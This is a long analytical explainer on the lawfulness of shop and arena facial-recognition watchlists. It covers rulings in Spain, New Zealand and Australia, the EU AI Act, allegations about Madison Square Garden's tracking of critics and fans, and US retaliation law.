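
British law allows a shop to scan faces without consent if the scanning is necessary to prevent crime, but no British court has decided when a private watchlist meets that condition. Authorities in Spain, New Zealand and Australia have ruled on particular systems. Their laws differ, but each authority had to decide whether a shop looking for the few people who have harmed it may scan everyone who walks in.

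Lawyers usually break this question into three tests. Face recognition is suitable if it helps with the problem. It is necessary if nothing less intrusive, such as extra guards, would work about as well. It is proportionate if the benefits justify the intrusion on everybody scanned, almost none of whom are on the list. A shop can therefore fail the proportionality test even if its list is excellent.

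### Mercadona's list of people under court orders

According to Hunton's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR*, Mercadona, Spain's largest supermarket chain, used face recognition in 48 shops for several months to detect people with criminal convictions or restraining orders, particularly those who had assaulted store employees or committed offences in a store. This was about as good a list as a shop can get, because courts had already judged the accusations behind the entries. A guard could not have added a customer out of spite, and a mistake like the one about Byron Long's cat treats would have been very unlikely.

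In July 2021 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, nonetheless fined Mercadona €2.52 million. To find the people on its list, the company had captured the faces of all its customers, including children, and of its employees. Enforcement Tracker's *Mercadona S.A* lists breaches of seven articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, including those on lawful basis, biometric data and collecting no more data than necessary. National Law Review reports that the AEPD also found Mercadona's risk assessment incomplete because it left out the risks to employees.

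A Barcelona court had reached a similar view that February, when it refused to let Mercadona use face recognition to enforce a ban on two convicted people. The judges thought this would protect the company's private interests, not the public interest. An order banning someone from a shop doesn't authorise the shop to scan thousands of other people.

The AEPD first set the fine at €3.15 million, then reduced it because Mercadona paid voluntarily. Both sums were small for a company with annual sales of more than €25 billion, so the finding that the system was unlawful probably mattered more. Mercadona removed the system and ended the pilot, according to the OECD's *Mercadona Fined for Unlawful Use of Facial Recognition AI in Stores* (2021).

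### EU law in late 2026

The GDPR still determines whether a shop in the EU may run a face watchlist. It restricts biometric and criminal data in much the same way as Britain's version. The ban on biometric identification has an exception for explicit consent, but getting that consent at a shop door is as impractical in Madrid as in Chicago. Another exception allows identification for reasons of substantial public interest, but only if EU or national law provides for the use and includes safeguards.

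British law applies the public-interest exception to preventing crime, but the AEPD did not accept that Spain had a similar law covering a supermarket's watchlist. This largely explains why Facewatch can operate in London while Mercadona had to stop, although both countries' rules come from the same regulation. Another EU country could pass a law like Britain's, so the Mercadona decision doesn't determine whether such watchlists are legal throughout the EU.

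The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act's ban on live face recognition in public places covers only law enforcement. The Act also bans building face databases by "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the internet or CCTV. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The scraping ban would cover a supplier that copied billions of pictures, as Clearview did, but probably not an arena that downloaded the portraits of particular lawyers.

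The Act classes a system like Mercadona's as high-risk. The supplier will have to test the system's accuracy and document how it works. The shop will have to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using the system on them. Two trained people will also have to confirm each match separately before the shop acts on it, much as Foodstuffs North Island already requires.

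Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Even after the duties start, a watchlist that complies with the AI Act will be unlawful if the GDPR forbids it.

Spain's regulator has remained strict. In November 2025 it fined the airport operator Aena just over €10 million for running a pilot that included face recognition without a data protection impact assessment, according to Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2962*. Aena wanted to speed passengers through its airports, not keep anyone out, but a retailer planning a watchlist would need the same kind of assessment.

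### The Foodstuffs North Island trial

Warner's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes New Zealand's Privacy Act as "purpose-driven not consent-driven". Foodstuffs North Island therefore did not need an exception to scan shoppers without their consent, but it had to show that the scanning was necessary for a lawful purpose. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended that the company run a trial, which he monitored.

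Most of the figures below come from the regulator's summary, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), and the company's account of the evaluation, Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). RNZ (2024) reports that the evaluators also compared changes in harmful behaviour in the trial stores with those in stores that did not use the system.

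| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stores with face recognition | 25 |
| Dates | 8 February to 7 September 2024 |
| Faces scanned, including repeat scans | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Alerts that staff confirmed | 1,208 |
| Alerts after which staff approached someone | About half |
| People known to have been wrongly approached | 9, of whom staff asked 2 to leave |
| Estimated fall in serious harmful behaviour | 16%, or about 100 events |

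Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, counted assaults, abuse and other aggressive or disorderly conduct as serious harm. It attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders, and the rest to deterrence. On those figures, staff prevented roughly one event for every 17 approaches.

An effect of this size is plausible. Repeat offenders caused almost 38% of all recorded incidents across the company's stores in the quarter when the trial ended, so keeping all of them out could have prevented roughly that share. The trial's estimated effect is less than half of that.

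### How certain the 16% is

The company's announcement gave no margin of error. If 16% equals 100 events, the stores had about 525 events with the system and would have had about 625 without it. Counts like these vary by chance. If Scarlatti had compared two groups of stores of the same size, and the events were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 35 to 165 events prevented, or roughly 5% to 27%.

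The real uncertainty is probably greater because the stores without face recognition stopped being a reliable comparison. Sagen's guest post for a civil liberties group, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, cites passages of the inquiry report showing that these stores became less willing to report incidents as the trial went on. The evaluators then relied more on how outcomes changed over time. The stores had also not been assigned at random.

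Missing reports from the comparison stores would have made those stores look safer than they were, and so made face recognition look less useful. But without a dependable comparison group, the system's effect is hard to separate from other changes over those months. A general fall in crime is an unlikely explanation, since the company recorded 41% more incidents across its stores in July to September 2024 than a year earlier.

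The estimate of incidents prevented also fell. In September 2024 the company announced that the trial had prevented about 130 incidents, according to Scoop's *Foodstuffs North Island’s Facial Recognition Trial Ends*. The company could not say what had happened to crime in the 25 stores themselves, RNZ reported. O'Shea (2024), in the Consumer NZ article *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*, questioned whether the numbers added up. Scarlatti's final estimate that December was about a quarter lower than the company's September figure.

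Webster put particular weight on violence. The inquiry report, as quoted in interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets*, says 12 of 85 incidents in the first half of the trial involved physical violence, compared with one of 48 in the second. If the 13 violent incidents had been spread at random among all 133, the second half would have had one or none only about 2% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence of a change, but not of its cause, because the stores used face recognition in both halves. The system may have worked better as lists grew and offenders learned about it, or something else may have changed.

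The trial probably reduced serious incidents, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. It is still much better evidence than the deterrence figures that British retailers have published. Its main weakness is that it could not show whether extra guards would have worked as well, because the comparison stores do not appear to have hired any. According to Sagen, most people in a company survey preferred more security staff in principle.

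### Counting the mistakes

Foodstuffs said it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". Staff confirmed only 69% of alerts, so that figure cannot be the share of alerts that were correct. If staff approached about 870 people, the nine known mistakes were about 1% of approaches.

The true number may be higher. Sagen reports that the inquiry estimated up to 13 cases in which staff had skipped the two-person check or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. She adds 104 cases with unclear notes, for a total of 117 potential failures. This is an upper limit, because many of the 104 may have been correct matches recorded badly, though a shop with such gaps in its notes can't show that they were.

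Scarlatti attributed all nine known mistakes to human error, but the equipment may have contributed. Alerts on staff's handheld devices showed an extreme close-up of the face, without hair or clothing, which made it harder to find the right person in the store. Webster recommended larger images. Poor watchlist pictures had also contributed to one serious misidentification, and he thought Foodstuffs should have checked for them before the trial began.

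The evaluators judged that face recognition probably increased the number of people falsely approached, because staff approached more people overall, but that the benefits outweighed this. Preventing about 11 incidents for every known mistake is reasonable if the incidents are assaults, but less clearly so if many are verbal abuse. Because the benefits go mostly to staff while the people wrongly accused are customers, a favourable total does not make the system fair to each person.

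### The Commissioner's conclusions and the new code

In June 2025 Webster found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, he called the intrusion high because the system collected every visitor's face, but he thought the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. These included rapid deletion of unmatched faces, separate lists for each store, a focus on seriously harmful behaviour and checks of each alert by two trained people. The company also raised its match threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial.

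Those safeguards were central to the ruling, so a system that shared its list nationally and let staff add anyone they disliked could not rely on it. Webster also wanted improvements before Foodstuffs made the system permanent, including a way to monitor whether skin tone affected its accuracy or how staff responded.

He was not confident that the software treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, because its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population. His Māori Reference Panel opposed using it in supermarkets at all. Warner reports that the panel feared the software would make blanket surveillance normal and could disproportionately harm Māori customers. The objection is especially strong for supermarkets because a person wrongly barred from one still has to buy food, and a small town may have no other.

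In July 2025 Webster issued the *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, 2025), which has the same legal force as the privacy principles in the Act. It has applied to new systems since 3 November 2025 and to existing ones since 3 August 2026. According to a summary in National Law Review, a business must assess whether its use of biometrics is effective and proportionate, tell people about that use and adopt safeguards. The code also generally forbids using biometrics to predict emotions or infer characteristics such as ethnicity. It lets a business run a time-limited trial to test whether a system works.

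Unlike the GDPR, the code gives businesses with a serious crime problem a clear way to run a watchlist lawfully, and retailers are using it. The hardware chain Bunnings was using face recognition in 32 North Island stores by June 2026, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026). Biometric Update reports that Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, cited the North Island results when it planned its own trial. Those results came from a trial with a damaged comparison group, and no South Island stores took part in it.

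In December 2026 Woolworths became the second of New Zealand's two big supermarket groups to use face recognition, with a trial in two Auckland stores. News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) says the company cited a 360% rise over four years in incidents involving weapons such as knives and machetes. Retailers are still waiting for the regulator's detailed advice on face recognition. In September the regulator was writing that advice but had no release date, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *How retailers can protect personal information* (2026).

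### Bunnings and the crime exception

Australian law starts closer to the European position. The Privacy Act treats biometric information as sensitive, and a business ordinarily needs consent to collect it. The Act waives consent in several "permitted general situations". The two that matter most to shops cover a serious threat to somebody's life, health or safety, and suspected unlawful activity or serious misconduct. In both, the business must reasonably believe that collecting the information is necessary to deal with the problem.

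Bunnings piloted face recognition for two months from November 2018, then used it in at least 62 stores in Victoria and New South Wales from January 2019 to November 2021, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. The system compared each visitor's face with those of people the company considered high-risk. After an alert, an employee compared the pictures and, if confident of the match, could notify guards and store managers.

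In late 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken the law. In her view, capturing every visitor's face was neither necessary nor proportionate, so the exceptions did not apply and the company needed consent. She also found that it had not properly informed customers and lacked suitable policies and procedures. She ordered it not to repeat the practice but imposed no fine.

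Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review Kind's findings. The tribunal agreed with her that the company had collected every visitor's face, although the system deleted unmatched ones within milliseconds. Bunnings conceded that the law sets no minimum time for a collection. If it did, a shop could avoid the rules by using a fast enough computer.

On 4 February 2026 the tribunal nonetheless ruled that Bunnings had not needed consent. It used Kind's three tests but applied them to a slightly different question, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings use of facial recognition technology*. Kind had considered whether the scanning was necessary, whereas the tribunal considered whether Bunnings had reasonably believed it was, given what the company knew at the time. A company can therefore comply even if it is wrong about a system's value,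 provided the facts would have convinced a reasonable person.

The tribunal also weighed the facts differently. Bunnings faced serious violence and theft by repeat offenders in large stores, where the tribunal noted that an attacker could take an axe or a drill from the shelves and use it as a weapon. The tribunal found no comparable alternative to face recognition. It accepted that the intrusion was significant but concluded that the benefits justified it, partly because data was deleted rapidly and kept secure.

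The company's evidence included examples of the system in use and an account of how it had considered other measures. This is weaker evidence of an effect on crime than Foodstuffs had, because examples can show that cameras recognised some offenders but not how many incidents would have happened without the cameras. The tribunal did not require a controlled trial, which is defensible when staff face armed customers but lets a retailer begin scanning without ever measuring whether crime falls.

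### Why the notice and governance breaches stood

The crime exceptions removed only the duty to get consent. Bunnings still had to tell customers what it was doing, describe it in its privacy policy and have proper procedures. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, reported that the tribunal upheld Kind's findings on all these points.

Requiring consent would make such a watchlist unworkable, as it does in Illinois, but the system can still recognise a listed thief when a clear sign is posted, and the sign may persuade him to leave. Bunnings therefore could not use its reasons for scanning without consent to justify scanning without proper notice.

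The tribunal thought Bunnings should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment before it began using face recognition. Bunnings had taken some precautions, but the tribunal called them ad hoc and reactive. The company had considered its options well enough to hold a reasonable belief, but it could know that its staff were in danger without thinking about what would happen to a wrongly matched customer. A formal assessment would have required it to think about that.

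A retailer can fix these breaches with signs, a better privacy policy and an assessment, all of which cost little compared with the cameras. The tribunal set aside the consent finding, the part of Kind's decision that could have kept face watchlists out of Australian shops.

### Kmart's refund fraud

Kmart, a discount chain with the same parent company as Bunnings, used face recognition in 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to try to stop refund fraud, in which people return stolen or otherwise ineligible goods for money. Kind ruled against Kmart in August 2025. She found that less intrusive methods were available, that the system was of limited use against fraud, and that scanning everyone who came in was disproportionate.

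| System | Whom the shop was looking for | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Mercadona, 48 shops | People with convictions or court orders | Unlawful, 2021 |
| Foodstuffs North Island, 25 shops | People it suspected of violence, threats or serious theft | Lawful with safeguards, 2025 |
| Bunnings, at least 62 shops | People it suspected of violence, theft or other misconduct | Scanning lawful without consent, notice and governance inadequate, 2026 |
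| Kmart, 28 shops | People committing refund fraud | Unlawful, 2025, under review |

Kmart has a harder case than Bunnings on each test. Refund fraud costs money but seldom puts anyone in danger. It also happens at a counter, where an employee can ask for a receipt or proof of identity. A shop could limit any face scans to people seeking refunds instead of scanning everyone at the entrance. But the exception for unlawful activity covers more than violence, and Kind decided the Kmart case before the tribunal had ruled on Bunnings.

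The OAIC has announced that the tribunal will hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027. If Kmart wins, the exception could cover most kinds of shop theft and fraud. If it loses, retailers will have a better idea of how serious the harm must be for the exception to apply.

### The regulator's response and the return of the cameras

Kind did not appeal against the Bunnings ruling. In a statement published by the OAIC, she told retailers to treat it as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". In August, Dino (2026) reported in *Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces* that her office had since updated its guidance to explain the exceptions and the governance it expects of businesses. Each business must still assess its own stores, so a bookshop, for example, could not rely on the danger of axes and drills.

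Retailers seem to have taken more encouragement from the ruling than she intended. In September 2026, Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* reported on face-recognition trials by Coles and Woolworths, Australia's two largest supermarket chains. According to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*, Bunnings plans to bring the technology back to its Australian stores after about five years without it, starting in South Australia in early 2027.

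The retail industry's case depends on a small number of people causing most of the trouble. *Retailers welcome WA’s facial recognition tech trail* (Kelly, 2026) cites figures from the Australian Retail Council, a trade group, showing that 10% of offenders commit about 60% of retail crime. In a poll the council commissioned, 81% of people supported using the technology for the narrow purpose of identifying anyone who had threatened staff with a weapon. Public concern about the technology in general has risen. According to the OAIC, 45% of Australians ranked it among the biggest privacy risks in 2026, up from 27% in 2023.

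Australia's parliament could set a different standard. The government committed in 2023 to new protections on face recognition and a test of whether a use of personal data is "fair and reasonable", but it has not implemented them, according to LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?*. Under such a test, a regulator could consider whether it was fair to bar a person, as well as whether the business had a permitted reason to scan faces.

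### A grudge list under these tests

An arena in Sydney that copied Madison Square Garden and listed every lawyer at the firms suing it would have no exception to rely on, so it would need consent from every visitor, much as in Illinois. Suing someone is neither unlawful activity nor serious misconduct, and a lawyer at a concert threatens nobody's safety. Bunnings could use the crime exceptions because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft, as Gadens explains, but the arena would have no such evidence about the lawyers.

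The arena's best argument would rest on a different exception, which covers information a business reasonably needs to establish or defend a legal claim and has a counterpart in the GDPR. Madison Square Garden's stated reasons, such as stopping lawyers from questioning its employees, would fit that wording. But the arena could tell its employees not to discuss the case, or ask the court to restrain a lawyer who misbehaved. Scanning a whole concert audience to keep out a lawyer's uninvolved colleagues also does very little to defend a claim. The argument should therefore fail both because less intrusive alternatives exist and because the scanning is disproportionate.

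According to Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future*, a business in New Zealand must justify its choice of targets by the purpose of its face-recognition system. Lawyers would not belong on a list whose stated purpose was preventing violence. If an arena instead said openly that it was scanning faces to exclude its opponents, it would have to show that this benefit justified the intrusion on everyone else, which would be very difficult.

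The arena would have an even weaker case in Spain. Mercadona could not lawfully scan its customers for people whom courts had ordered to stay away, and a private dispute would not be a stronger reason than a court order.

In all these countries, a visitor who was not on the list could complain about being scanned. A regulator could therefore stop the system without deciding whether the owner had a right to refuse the lawyers. Under New York's law on ticket holders, by contrast, only someone a venue had turned away had a claim.

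These tests protect critics less when a business with a real crime problem adds a few of them to a lawful list, because regulators mainly assess the system as a whole. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the Bunnings database included people involved in "other inappropriate or criminal conduct", and "inappropriate" could cover filming in the shop or arguing with a manager. If staff entered a persistent complainer as a "security risk", the shop's signs and impact assessment would stay the same, and one more name among hundreds would hardly affect its alert statistics.

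The "security risk" label should still fail if a regulator examined the entry, because a reasonable belief needs facts and the label does not record what the person did, when, or how anyone knows. But a regulator would probably examine the entry only after a complaint, and the person may not know that it exists. An owner could also ban a critic and then list them for trespassing when they came back, turning a private dislike into a record of suspected unlawful activity. Foodstuffs North Island's rules avoid this by counting a breach of a trespass notice only if the store issued the notice for harmful behaviour.

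The two-person check on new entries makes a vague accusation harder to enter, though both people work for the store and may find it hard to refuse an owner who wants somebody kept out. New Zealand's code gives people a right to see their biometric information and ask for corrections, which helps those who suspect they are on a list. To find the other bad entries, someone from outside the business would have to check the accusations in a sample of the list against the evidence.

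## Lists of critics and activists, and what retaliation law covers, 2025–2026

Madison Square Garden Entertainment told the lawyers it barred that they were on its exclusion list and why. In 2025 and 2026, a former employee, several journalists and a group of hackers made public evidence that the company had watched or kept files on people other than opposing lawyers. Little of this evidence shows that face recognition played a part. American law protects customers from retaliation much less than it protects employees, so some of these people would have no retaliation claim even if every report about them were true.

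### A former security executive's allegations

Donald Ingrasselino, a former vice-president of security at the company, sued it in federal court in Manhattan on 25 September 2025. According to his law firm, Reavis Page Jump, he alleges that the company discriminated against him because of his age and type 1 diabetes, and fired him after he repeatedly objected to its surveillance.

In *How MSG became Maximum Spy Garden under Knicks owner James Dolan* (Silverman, 2025), Ingrasselino says he had orders to search people's social security numbers, tax records and family photographs for pressure points, to "target personal enemies of the Company". The alleged targets included employees, vendors and the state liquor authority. He also says that he refused an order to record conversations with a woman who had sued Dolan for sexual assault, and that the company fired him a month later. A judge had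 dismissed her case in 2024.

His most specific allegation about a customer concerns a transgender woman he calls Mia, who had socialised with some of the Knicks. He alleges that John Eversole, the company's chief security officer, told him to keep "him, or it, or whatever it is" away from the players. According to S.T.O.P. (2025), a New York anti-surveillance group, he also alleges that the company used face recognition to target Mia, perceived critics of Dolan and visitors who had used foul language.

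All of this is one man's account in a court filing. Ingrasselino was senior enough to know what the security department did, but he is in a dispute with his former employer, which called the allegations "baseless". According to Law360's *Ingrasselino v. Madison Square Garden Entertainment Corp. et al*, the company asked the judge in November 2025 to remove his lawyer from the case because the lawyer might have to testify, and Ingrasselino opposed the request in January. No court appears to have ruled on his surveillance claims.

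### The "Ban Dolan" shirt

Frank Miller Jr. of Seattle went to Radio City Music Hall on 24 March 2025 for a concert with his parents on their wedding anniversary. Guards stopped the line and talked about a "potential P-five", Cassius reports. They gave him written notice that he was on a ban list and would be trespassing if he returned to any of the company's venues, according to an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Madison Square Garden Bans Fan After Surveillance System IDs Him as Critic*.

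Staff told Miller he was banned over an incident at the Garden in 2021. Miller said he had not been there for nearly two decades. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he then remembered designing a shirt in 2021 that changed an old Knicks logo to read "Ban Dolan". He had made it in response to the removal of Charles Oakley, a former Knicks player, from a game in 2017. Gizmodo says Miller never wore the shirt to the venue.

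The company said that Miller had violated its code of conduct, so it disputes only the reason for the ban. If the violation was the shirt, the company applied its visitor rules to something he did elsewhere, though it may have meant other conduct.

Nobody has shown that face recognition identified Miller, though headlines said it did. The accounts differ on when guards stopped him. In one, they approached him in the metal-detector line, which would suggest that a camera had recognised him. In the other, they pulled him aside after scanning his ticket, so they could have identified him from the booking.

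Oakley had sued the company, alleging that its guards assaulted him. In August 2026 a judge ruled that he had produced no evidence of this, according to ABC7 New York's *Judge dismisses Charles Oakley's assault case against MSG* (2026).

### The fan WIRED called Nina Richards

In April 2026 WIRED published an investigation by Noah Shachtman and Robert Silverman describing how the company had tracked a transgender fan for two years. They called her Nina Richards to protect her privacy. She is apparently the woman in Ingrasselino's lawsuit.

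Shachtman described the evidence in an interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Shocking Secrets of MSG’s Surveillance Machine* (2026). Richards held a season ticket and knew many of the staff and players. The reporters had obtained an internal surveillance report that recorded her movements second by second at a game on Pride Night, including when she entered and left the bathroom. The company later banned her after a legal dispute, but Shachtman did not know the details.

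The surveillance report is better evidence than the suit because it is an internal company document written before the dispute became public. It shows that staff followed her very closely on at least one night, but not why. A former security employee told WIRED that the company had targeted her solely because of her gender identity. If that employee was Ingrasselino, the article and the suit rely on the same person for the motive.

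The report, as Shachtman described it, doesn't show whether the company used face recognition on her either. Operators who already knew what she looked like could have produced the same log by following her from camera to camera.

WIRED also obtained screenshots from the Sphere, Dolan's Las Vegas venue, showing that the system there had labelled a girl of about 8 to 10 a "priority 8". Shachtman described this as the highest level of threat in the area. The "P-five" that Miller heard may be a level on a similar scale. OutKick's *Knicks Owner James Dolan Is So Thin-Skinned He's Using Facial Recognition* repeats second-hand claims of a six-level system for classing fans who criticise Dolan. The company said the original article contained multiple inaccuracies, and six levels would not fit a scale that goes up to eight.

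### A file on three activists

In June 2026 ShinyHunters, a criminal hacking group, published 45 gigabytes of data it had stolen from the company. Cox (2026) reported in *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition* that the data included a folder named "Activists". The folder contained a document about three critics of the company's use of face recognition: Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, Albert Fox Cahn of S.T.O.P. and Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

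The document gave each person's background, contact details where available, follower counts and past comments on the subject. It also included screenshots of tweets, one in which Greer asked who on the city council might introduce a ban like Portland's. It was dated 23 December 2022, the day after The New York Times covered the lawyer ban. Other employees could probably read it, because it was on a shared company system. Its author is unknown, and the company did not reply to Cox.

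Companies often keep notes on their critics' public statements, and a press officer preparing for hostile coverage might make much the same file. There is no sign that anyone added the three activists' faces to a watchlist or refused them entry. If the company later barred one of them, however, the file would matter as evidence that it knew who its critics were and what they had said.

### The suit against WIRED

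WIRED used the stolen data for a second story on 9 July 2026, headlined "Madison Square Garden Kept a List of Gay Celebrities". It reported that Madison Square Garden had given about 400 celebrities "risk scores", according to IQ Magazine's *Madison Square Garden sues Wired for ‘defamatory’ celebrity tracking claims* (2026). A week later the company sued WIRED's publisher, two of its reporters and its editorial director for defamation.

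In its *Verified Complaint* (2026), Madison Square Garden Entertainment accepts that its customer database has a field for sexual orientation, but says it used the field for things like invitations to Pride events, never to exclude anyone. It says the "list" existed only because the reporters had filtered about 40,000 records for the 93 people tagged "LGBTQIA". It also says that only two members of its physical security staff can open the database, and that neither can see the orientation field.

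The company also gives figures to show that gay celebrities did not get extra scrutiny:

| Orientation tag | Records | Records with a "Threat Management" note | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQIA | 93 | 4 | 4% |
| Heterosexual | About 1,100 | 96 | 9% |

These numbers are too small to show that gay celebrities were under less suspicion, since a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in ten. But they don't support the idea that a gay celebrity was more likely to get such a note, though one of the four notes could still have been written for a bad reason.

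Shachtman, however, said a source in the company's security operation had told him that the risk scores reflected whether a celebrity might say something negative about Dolan, and that the company kept real security threats in a separate database. The company agrees that the databases are separate. So the celebrity records may have been a list of potential critics, but even on WIRED's account they were neither a face watchlist nor the list that guards used at the door.

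The company says it has permanently banned only about 120 people in the past five years, and that they can apply to return. This figure is compatible with reports that its lawyer ban affected thousands, because those bans end with the lawsuit. Miller's ban is presumably one of the roughly 120.

The company is suing only over statements in the July article and its publicity. It calls WIRED's earlier coverage false in general terms but is not suing over the April account of the transgender fan, although New York allows a year to bring a defamation claim. *MSG sues Wired for defamation* (Roush, 2026) reports that WIRED stood by its reporting and called the suit "baseless and ridiculous". No ruling appears to have become public by December 2026.

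### What a retaliation claim requires

In everyday speech, barring someone for making a rude shirt is retaliation. In law, a person claiming retaliation generally has to prove three things:

- They did something the statute protects, such as complaining about discrimination ("protected activity").
- The defendant then did something harmful enough to count ("adverse action").
- The defendant did it because of the protected activity (the "causal link"), which also means it must have known about that activity.

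Most customers fail the first requirement of a retaliation claim. Retaliation rules usually belong to a particular law and protect people who use or support that law. They don't protect criticism in general.

More of these laws protect employees. New York's whistleblower statute, for example, protects workers who object to a practice they reasonably believe is illegal. Ingrasselino may have a retaliation claim if he can prove that the company fired him for objecting to illegal surveillance, but the people under surveillance would have to rely on another law.

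### The federal laws

Title II of the Civil Rights Act prohibits businesses from punishing people for exercising their rights under it. Those rights concern only race, colour, religion and national origin, so Title II would protect a Black fan barred from an arena for complaining of racial discrimination, but not a fan barred for complaining about the team's owner. A customer who wins gets a court order and usually legal fees, but no damages.

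The Americans with Disabilities Act bars retaliation against anyone who opposes disability discrimination or helps with a case about it, including a lawyer who sues an arena over wheelchair access. Under this law too, a customer who sues a business generally gets a court order, not damages.

A Reconstruction-era statute, 42 U.S.C. § 1985(2), looks more promising for lawyers. It forbids people to conspire to deter a party or witness in federal court by "force, intimidation, or threat", or to injure them for having attended or testified. The Supreme Court held in *Kush v. Rutledge* (1983) that, under this part of the statute, the conspirators need not be motivated by hostility toward a racial or similar group. If an arena revoked a plaintiff's season tickets, the plaintiff might argue that the loss was an injury to property.

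However, the statute fits the lawyer ban badly. A lawyer is normally neither a party nor a witness. A conspiracy needs at least two people, and federal courts in New York generally treat a company and its employees as a single entity. Many injury claims against arenas are also in state courts, which come under a different part of § 1985(2). That part does require the plaintiff to prove an intent to deny equal protection of the laws.

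### New York and California

The New York State and New York City human rights laws are much more useful. Both apply to arenas as well as theatres and forbid businesses open to the public from discriminating by gender identity, which Title II does not mention. They also forbid retaliation against "any person" who has opposed discrimination or assisted in a case under the law, so the victim doesn't have to be an employee.

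City law is the broader of the two. It covers any harm reasonably likely to deter someone from protected activity, even if that harm falls short of a ban, and retaliation need only be part of the reason for it. A customer can sue for damages and for a court order to let them in. These remedies are much stronger than those under section 40-b, the state's ticket-holder law, for which courts have allowed only a small penalty.

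But neither law protects people for suing over a broken ankle, or for saying that Dolan should sell the Knicks.

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which applies to businesses in that state, seems at first to go further. It lists characteristics such as race, sex and disability, and sets minimum damages of $4,000 per violation. In *In re Cox* (1970), which involved a shopping centre and a man whose friend had long hair and dressed unconventionally, the state's supreme court treated the list as examples and held that a business could not exclude people arbitrarily.

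Later rulings narrowed this. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), the same court limited additions to the Act's list to personal characteristics like those already on it, and in *Koebke v. Bernardo Heights Country Club* (2005) it described these as traits or choices fundamental to someone's identity and beliefs. In *Roth v. Rhodes* (1994), a lower court held that the Act did not protect a podiatrist whom a medical building refused as a tenant because of his profession. A lawyer barred from a Los Angeles arena would face the same objection. An activist could argue that political beliefs are fundamental to identity, but that argument would be weak for an opinion about a basketball team's owner.

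### Who would have a claim

Suppose that an arena in New York City bars each of these people. The best claim each would have is as follows.

| Person | Best claim | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer suing the venue for discrimination | Retaliation, under state and city law | Strong |
| Lawyer suing the venue over an injury | Section 40-b, if the event is a concert or play | Good, but worth at most $500 and the ticket price |
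| That lawyer's uninvolved colleague | Retaliation if the case is about discrimination, otherwise section 40-b | Uncertain for retaliation |
| Shirt designer | Section 40-b | Good for a concert, nothing for a game |
| Activist against face recognition | Retaliation, if the activist had objected to discrimination | Moderate |
| Transgender fan | Gender-identity discrimination, under state and city law | Strong if she can prove the reason |

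A lawyer who represents an usher in a discrimination suit is assisting in a case under the human rights laws. If the company sends her a letter barring her because of that suit, the letter is evidence that the suit caused the ban. The company would probably reply that it bars all opposing lawyers, not just those in discrimination cases. That might persuade a judge that the company bore no special grudge, but the lawyer would still have been barred because of a protected suit. John Scola, the lawyer for an injured police officer, has no such claim, because his client is suing over an injury.

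A colleague at the same firm who had no part in the discrimination case has not done anything protected. The colleague's best argument comes from employment law. In *Thompson v. North American Stainless* (2011), an employer fired a woman's fiancé after she filed a sex discrimination charge. The US Supreme Court let him sue because hurting him was the employer's way of punishing her. A ban on a whole firm similarly puts pressure on one lawyer through the others. But colleagues are less close than an engaged couple, and a New York court would have to extend the reasoning to customers. The colleague would also need to prove that the underlying case was about discrimination and that the company barred the firm because of it, which the company's letters would probably establish.

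The shirt Miller designed was a comment on Dolan, not a complaint about discrimination, so no retaliation law covers it. Section 40-b helps him more because it doesn't depend on the owner's motive. He would have to show that he had a valid ticket to a concert and arrived at a reasonable time, but not who put him on the list or why. The company would then have to show that an exception applies, such as abusive behaviour at the venue, which is difficult if he had not been there for nearly twenty years.

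An activist who asks the city council to ban face scanning is engaging in political speech, which the human rights laws don't protect as such. An activist who says that an arena's cameras discriminate against Black or transgender visitors has a better argument, because that is opposition to something the law forbids. The activist must have reasonably believed the claim but need not have been right. A retaliation claim also requires an adverse action. The three people in the "Activists" folder do not appear to have suffered one, and a file can hardly deter people who don't know about it. If the company barred one of them for complaining of discrimination, the file would help prove that the company knew about the complaint.

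The transgender fan's main claim is for discrimination, so she doesn't need to have complained about anything first. She would have to prove that the company watched or banned her at least partly because she is transgender. Eversole's alleged remark would be strong evidence if a court believed Ingrasselino. The company could answer that it wanted to keep any overfamiliar fan away from the players, so its treatment of other fans who socialised with them would matter a great deal. If the legal dispute before her ban included a complaint of discrimination, she may also have a retaliation claim. A settlement of that dispute could have ended both claims.

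Her claim doesn't depend on section 40-b, so even a ban from a basketball game is illegal if gender identity was the reason.

### Finding out about a secret entry

Someone who suspects they are on a secret list often needs facts from the company's records to make a legal claim plausible. But a court can usually order the company to hand over those records only after the person has filed a complaint that already contains enough facts to do so.

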